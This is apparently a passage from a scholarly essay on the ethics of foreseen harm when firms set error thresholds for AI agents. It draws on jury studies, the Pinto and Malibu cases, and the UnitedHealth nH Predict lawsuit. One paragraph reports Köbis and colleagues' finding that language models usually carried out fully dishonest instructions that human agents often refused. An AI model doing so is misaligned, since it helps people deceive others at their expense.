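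Before the first reports, Waymo may have had no reason to suspect the fault. Its confidence on 17 November may also have been reasonable, but once the school district reported further incidents, the company had specific evidence against that belief and a duty to check it again. In the meantime, avoiding a few streets for a few hours a day would have reduced the risk with little disruption. None of this shows that Waymo failed to investigate properly, but its good record on other kinds of crash could not have excused it from investigating, because that record was not evidence of whether the cars now stopped for school buses.

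People who set a threshold can also foresee that their estimates may be wrong. The insurer's managers could decide in advance how many wrongful refusals would make them suspend the agents, and start with threshold B or a small share of the claims until they had better evidence. If they know that their test was weak and still let the agents decide a million claims at threshold A, they cannot treat a 3% error rate as simply bad luck. They risked other people's payouts by trusting the test, and they have to justify that risk as well as the 1% error rate they meant to accept.

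## How people and courts judge harm that was accepted in advance

Managers who test their AI agents and write down how many wrongful refusals they expect create a document that a claimant's lawyer can later read to a jury, while managers who never estimate the number leave no such record. The first group seems to have behaved better, since they gave themselves the chance to choose a less harmful threshold. Yet many people feel that a harm is worse when someone calculated it and went ahead anyway, and American juries have sometimes punished companies heavily for doing so.

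### Tribe's objection to a stated number

The American legal scholar Laurence Tribe (1971) defended a version of this feeling in *Trial by Mathematics*, a response to a proposal that jurors use probability theory to combine the evidence in a criminal trial. Jurors who did this might conclude that there was a 95% chance the defendant was guilty. If they then convicted him, they would be telling him that there was a 1 in 20 chance he was innocent, and that they would rather take that risk than ask for better proof.

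Tribe knew that courts convict innocent people, but he argued that jurors who try to be certain do not intend their mistakes, whereas jurors who work to an acceptable level of risk deliberately expose the defendant to it. In a footnote he imagined a system that convicts perhaps one innocent man in a hundred even though every jury tries to avoid mistakes. He thought this "vastly different" from telling juries to aim for an error rate of 1%, or even 0.1%, although juries aiming for 0.1% might convict fewer innocent people. He feared that stating such figures openly would make the public more callous about wrongful convictions and less confident of being safe from them.

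The insurer's managers could answer that they don't aim at an error rate either. A target of refusing 1% of honest claimants would require their agents to find more honest people to refuse whenever the total fell short, which nobody wants. Tribe's other complaint is harder to answer, because an agent that refuses every claim scoring 0.8 or more does so despite a recorded doubt. An honest claimant who scored 0.82 could discover that the company put the chance that she was honest at nearly 1 in 5 and refused her anyway. A human adjuster who felt sure she was lying would have made the same mistake without accepting that doubt.

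Tribe limited this argument to criminal cases, and perhaps to serious ones. He also distinguished jurors from lawmakers. Anyone choosing a standard of proof for a whole system, he wrote, would want to know how many innocent people it would convict and how many guilty people it would acquit. Managers who set a threshold are in the lawmaker's position, so his argument doesn't excuse them from measuring the errors their threshold causes. He allowed that if courts did punish people despite a measured doubt, useful reforms could follow from forcing them to admit it. AI agents that compare scores with a threshold do act despite a measured doubt, which is a reason for the insurer to publish its figures.

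Tribe also objected that formulas that set the threshold by the relative harm of the two errors treat a wrongful conviction as equally bad however it happens. He thought it worse to convict an innocent person whose guilt had seemed only a little more likely than not than one whose guilt had seemed virtually certain. To include this in the insurer's calculation, suppose a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a missed fraud when the evidence seemed to leave no doubt, and that each percentage point of doubt adds one to that number. The best threshold then rises from 0.90 to about 0.94. Tribe showed that with some other assumptions there might be no single best threshold. An insurer that accepted his objection would usually demand stronger evidence, but it would still decide by calculation.

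### Whether a careful analysis is evidence of guilt

Kenneth Simons argues that a careful cost-benefit analysis is not in itself evidence of culpability. Suppose two carmakers fit the same fuel tank, but only one has calculated how many people will burn to death and what a safer tank would cost. The same number of people will die in each company's cars. If we condemn only the company that did the analysis, we reward the other for its ignorance, and lawyers will advise the next carmaker not to do one. That carmaker may then miss a cheap improvement that the analysis would have revealed.

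This fits Simons's general view that blame depends on whether a risk was justified, not on how well someone could predict the total harm. A company's analysis may still reveal fault, for example if it shows that the company rejected a cheap remedy, or counted only its own legal costs and ignored what its customers would suffer. The fault lies in that decision or omission, and the analysis is only evidence of it.

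Jurors may not draw this distinction. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. Different versions of the case varied whether the company had carried out a risk analysis and, if so, what kind. People were more likely to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim to punish the defendant, if the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. Viscusi found that even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. A company that had done a reasonable analysis could therefore fare worse than a negligent one that had done none.

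Jurors also set larger penalties for companies that followed government practice and used a higher value of life in their calculations. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors used the company's figure as an anchor, a starting point that pulled their own figure upwards. The result is odd because a company that puts a higher value on life will find more safety improvements worth buying, so the jurors were punishing the more protective method more heavily.

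In a later experiment, reported in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the amount varied with how the trial presented the analysis. In a second experiment, jurors received model instructions intended to produce economically efficient awards, but seemed unwilling or unable to follow them. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found a sample of state judges less prone to mistaken beliefs about risk and less inclined to think that no risk is acceptable.

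The jurors' view has some merit. A regulator weighs lives against costs on behalf of the public, which bears both, but a carmaker that makes the same calculation keeps the savings while its customers bear the risk. Jurors could reasonably expect the carmaker to do more than repeat the regulator's calculation. They may also have been thinking of the Ford Pinto. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought Viscusi's result should surprise nobody after that controversy. The people in the experiment also answered individually, whereas a real jury hears both sides argue and must reach a verdict together.

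### Judging a risk after the accident

Juries judge a risk after it has caused harm, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely than it would have seemed beforehand. To study this bias, Reid Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi gave people the same story about a dangerous railway but told only some of them that an accident had happened. They reported a strong hindsight effect, which was weaker in judges than in jurors, and concluded that juries are bad at managing risk. Richard Lempert replied in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that their work did not make a case for changing the law.

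It can be reasonable to raise one's estimate of a risk after an accident. Suppose an expert thinks a railway's yearly chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. If there is an accident within the year, the expert should be about 91% confident that the higher figure is right. But it would be a mistake to blame the company as if it had known this the year before.

Hindsight affects how people judge a single refused claim more than how they judge the insurer's yearly total. The managers forecast 9,800 wrongful refusals at threshold A, so they knew in advance that there would be some. But once a court knows that a particular claimant was honest, the missing receipts in her file will look like an innocent mistake that anyone should have recognised. To judge the refusal fairly, the court would have to see her file among fraudulent claims that looked the same.

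### The Pinto and the Malibu

In 1972, a car in California hit a stalled Ford Pinto from behind, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. In 1978, a jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

In the version of the story most people know, Ford calculated that letting people burn was cheaper than spending $11 a car to protect them. MacCoun repeated this version in his comment on Viscusi. There was a document that set a cost of $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million, against a benefit of about $49.5 million from avoiding 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles.

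The legal scholar Gary Schwartz had corrected this account of the Ford document in 1991. Ford had sent the document to the federal road safety regulator to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. Its figures covered cars and light trucks across the American industry, and it was not about the Pinto or rear-end collisions. The value of about $200,000 for a life came from the regulator. The judge in Grimshaw's case did not let the jury see the document, so it cannot explain the verdict.

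Schwartz did not clear Ford. The jury heard evidence that the company's own crash tests had shown the fuel tank to be vulnerable, and that Ford had decided against inexpensive ways of protecting it. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, although its record on fires after rear collisions was worse. A defender of Simons could accept all this and say that Ford's fault, if the jury was right, was leaving out a cheap and worthwhile protection, and that it would have been just as much at fault if nobody there had written down a number.

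The General Motors case is better evidence that juries punish calculation. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people badly burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi writes that this was the largest punitive award ever made in a personal injury case, and that it arose partly because GM had explicitly analysed fire risks and the cost of changing the design. In a 1973 memo, a GM engineer had multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 and divided the result by the 41 million GM cars on the road, which came to about $2.40 a car. The judge reduced the punitive award to about $1.09 billion.

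Both judges thought that the company deserved punishment but that the jury had gone much too far. Neither reduction settles whether the analysis made the company's conduct worse. An insurer that keeps good records of its error rate can expect similar trouble, which is an argument for giving honest testing some legal protection. That protection should not cover a decision to ignore the results, because companies would then commission tests just to hide what they know.

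### When people call a side effect intentional

Ordinary people may also reject the managers' defence that they foresaw the wrongful refusals but didn't intend them. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman whose vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much money as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes.

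Other people heard the same story, except that the programme would *help* the environment. The chairman was just as indifferent, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. In both stories he expected the effect but did not want it for its own sake. So people's use of "intentionally" seems to depend partly on whether the effect is good or bad.

Some philosophers conclude that moral judgment distorts our view of other people's minds, while others think it was always part of what "intentionally" means. Duff's account of responsibility is compatible with the second view, since he thinks people can bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it.

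The chairman's callousness also seems to matter. Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian reported in 2008 on a city planner who cleans up pollution knowing that it will put people out of work, and who says he feels terrible about the lost jobs. Most people did not say that he increased unemployment intentionally. Managers who regret the wrongful refusals and spend money on reducing them may therefore be judged less harshly than the chairman, although they also know what will happen. That would only change how people describe the managers and would not help the 9,800 claimants.

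### Victims nobody has identified

If identified victims move us more than statistical ones, people may judge someone who sets a threshold for many cases less harshly than an adjuster who reviews a single file. Contractualists disagree about whether the difference between identified and statistical victims should matter morally, and psychologists have tried to measure whether it affects people's judgments.

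In a 2003 experiment by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, everyone in a group received $10, and then some of them lost it. Those who still had their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. The experimenters had already drawn the number for some givers and were about to draw it for others. People gave more when the number had already been drawn, although they learned nothing else about the recipient in either case. The researchers also found that people donated more towards a house for a needy family when the charity had already selected the family than when it had yet to do so. In 2005 they reported that people also punished a wrongdoer more heavily once the draw had settled who it was. Similarly, a claimant may be less angry when she can blame only "the company" than when she knows which manager chose the threshold.

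The wider research shows a weaker effect. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. That accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in this willingness. The effect was clearest when people saw a photograph of a single child in poverty.

In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated a 2007 study with about 1,000 people. In the original, people who read about a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali gave roughly twice as much as people who read statistics about hunger in Africa. The repetition found no such effect. This counts heavily against the popular belief that people respond more to one identified victim than to statistics about many. It counts less against the experiment with the drawn numbers, where nobody saw a face or read a story, but that experiment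 also needs to be repeated with a large sample.

In war, an unidentified person's *status* may be unknown, as well as their name. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2021), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, asked 2,204 people in five experiments whether a military pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if this would also kill a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. The same pattern appeared when the war was fictional. British participants were less willing to bomb than Americans, which Danielson and colleagues attribute to different attitudes towards total war, the idea that armies need not distinguish civilian from military targets.

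Danielson and colleagues call this a potentially deadly bias, because people seem to presume that an unknown bystander is guilty. Some increase is reasonable. If half of the people found beside such targets were enemy fighters, an unknown bystander would be less likely to be innocent than a known civilian. But the participants had no such figure, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In an army that lets AI agents nominate targets, an officer who sees only a score may also presume guilt, and so give the least careful scrutiny to a man who most needs it because the system marked him wrongly.

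### What people's reactions can prove

Philosophers on every side of this debate rely on reactions to cases such as Simons's tunnel builders. Experiments can test whether people react as a philosopher supposes, and can help a company predict what a jury will do. They can't show that the reaction is right, since most people might be wrong.

Experiments can sometimes give us a reason to distrust a reaction by showing that it changes with something irrelevant, but they can't establish what is irrelevant. When people give more because a number has already been drawn, an economist may see a plain mistake. Steuwer might see a rough understanding of something true, because he thinks victims whose fate is already settled have a stronger complaint. Similarly, Viscusi thinks jurors err when they punish a sound cost-benefit analysis, because he thinks such an analysis is the right way to decide about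 safety. Heinzerling would say the jurors had understood something he missed.

Some findings do count against a position, though. If people judge a company more harshly for assigning a higher value to life in its calculations, it is hard to think of a moral theory that would justify this. Even a theorist who objects to pricing lives at all has no reason to prefer the lower price.

### Giving a machine a goal instead of a rule

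Tribe worried about what happens when people state a number openly. An experiment by Nils Köbis and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, suggests that leaving the number unstated has dangers too. People rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them. Those who had to write explicit rules for the machine, such as which number to report for each roll, were less honest, but most still told the truth. Among those who only set a goal, by choosing a point on a scale between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% stayed honest.

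A likely explanation is that setting a goal lets people profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid seeing that they are asking for a lie. Köbis and colleagues also found that language models usually carried out fully dishonest instructions, whereas human agents given the same instructions often refused, even though refusing would have lost them money.

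The task involved small sums and deliberate cheating, so it doesn't measure how managers choose error rates, but the insurer faces a similar choice. Its managers could set a threshold of 0.8 and learn from tests that 9,800 honest people will lose their payouts, or they could tell the agents to "reduce losses from doubtful claims" and let them work out how. The agents might refuse the same people either way, but with the vaguer instruction nobody has to look at the trade-off, and the managers can later say they never asked for it. Punishing companies for explicit calculations would push them towards vague instructions.

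### The lawsuit over nH Predict

An American court is now hearing a dispute about a real insurer's use of such a system. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to deny care that its policies promised. The program compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient should need.

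Potter also reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, the employees who were supposed to check the program had a strong reason to agree with it. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that it did not cover the care Lokken received after the refusal, but denies the central allegations and any liability.

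The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the share of refusals that were reversed among patients who appealed. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure is weak evidence of how often refusals were wrong overall. Assuming one refusal per patient, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals at those rates. Potter reports that patients in all private Medicare plans in 2023 appealed about 12% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, which would be about 12,000 appeals and more than 9,600 reversals for the same number of refusals.

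| Of 100,000 refusals | Figures in the complaint | All private Medicare plans, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 200 | 12,000 |
| Reversed on appeal | 180 | About 9,600 |
| Upheld on appeal | 20 | About 2,400 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | 88,000 |
| Share wrong if every unappealed refusal was right | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Share wrong if every unappealed refusal was wrong | 99.98% | 97.6% |

Even if the appeals always reached the right answer, the complaint's figures would be compatible with almost any error rate. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the share of all refusals that were wrong. But patients who are too ill or confused to appeal may have equally strong cases. A reversed refusal may also have been reasonable when it was made, because the patient may have supplied new records afterward. All these figures are shares of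 refusals, so they don't give the chance that a patient with a valid request will be refused. To find the share of refusals that were wrong, the company would have to examine a random sample of them, including those that were never appealed. If doctors reviewed 400 refusals and found 25% of them wrong, the true share would probably be between about 21% and 29%.

The reversal rate is still a warning. A company that loses nine out of ten appeals has strong reason to examine the refusals that nobody challenged, though it may have little financial reason to do so. If our hypothetical insurer had the same rates of appeal and reversal, wrongly refusing a $5,000 claim would cost it an average of $9 in payments after appeals. An analysis that entered $9 as the harm of a wrongful refusal would be strong evidence of culpability, because that figure covers only the company's loss and leaves out the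 claimant's.

The judge in the UnitedHealth case may never have to say what error rate is acceptable. In February 2025 he dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims based on the insurance contract continue, as Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) explains. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, those claims depend on the company's promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide what to cover. If a program decided instead, the company could have broken that promise even if the program was more accurate than the physicians.

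In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many documents, including pay and performance records for the staff involved and papers from its internal AI review board, as Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports. These records might show whether the company wanted more refusals or merely expected some to be wrong. The court also noted a Senate investigation's finding that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled, though this increase doesn't show how many of the extra refusals were mistaken.

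The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone affected. Under its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission, and the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because on 1 September the court gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

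At the same hearing the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The company wants this defence because of how the plaintiffs propose to measure their loss. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for their insurance, because they would have paid less had they known nH Predict would replace the promised review. On that theory, everyone who bought a policy was harmed *ex ante*. A customer who never made a claim could recover money, and so could a patient whose claim was correctly refused using the program. The plaintiffs also propose an alternative measure based on the broken contract terms, which is closer to what Lokken's family say they lost.
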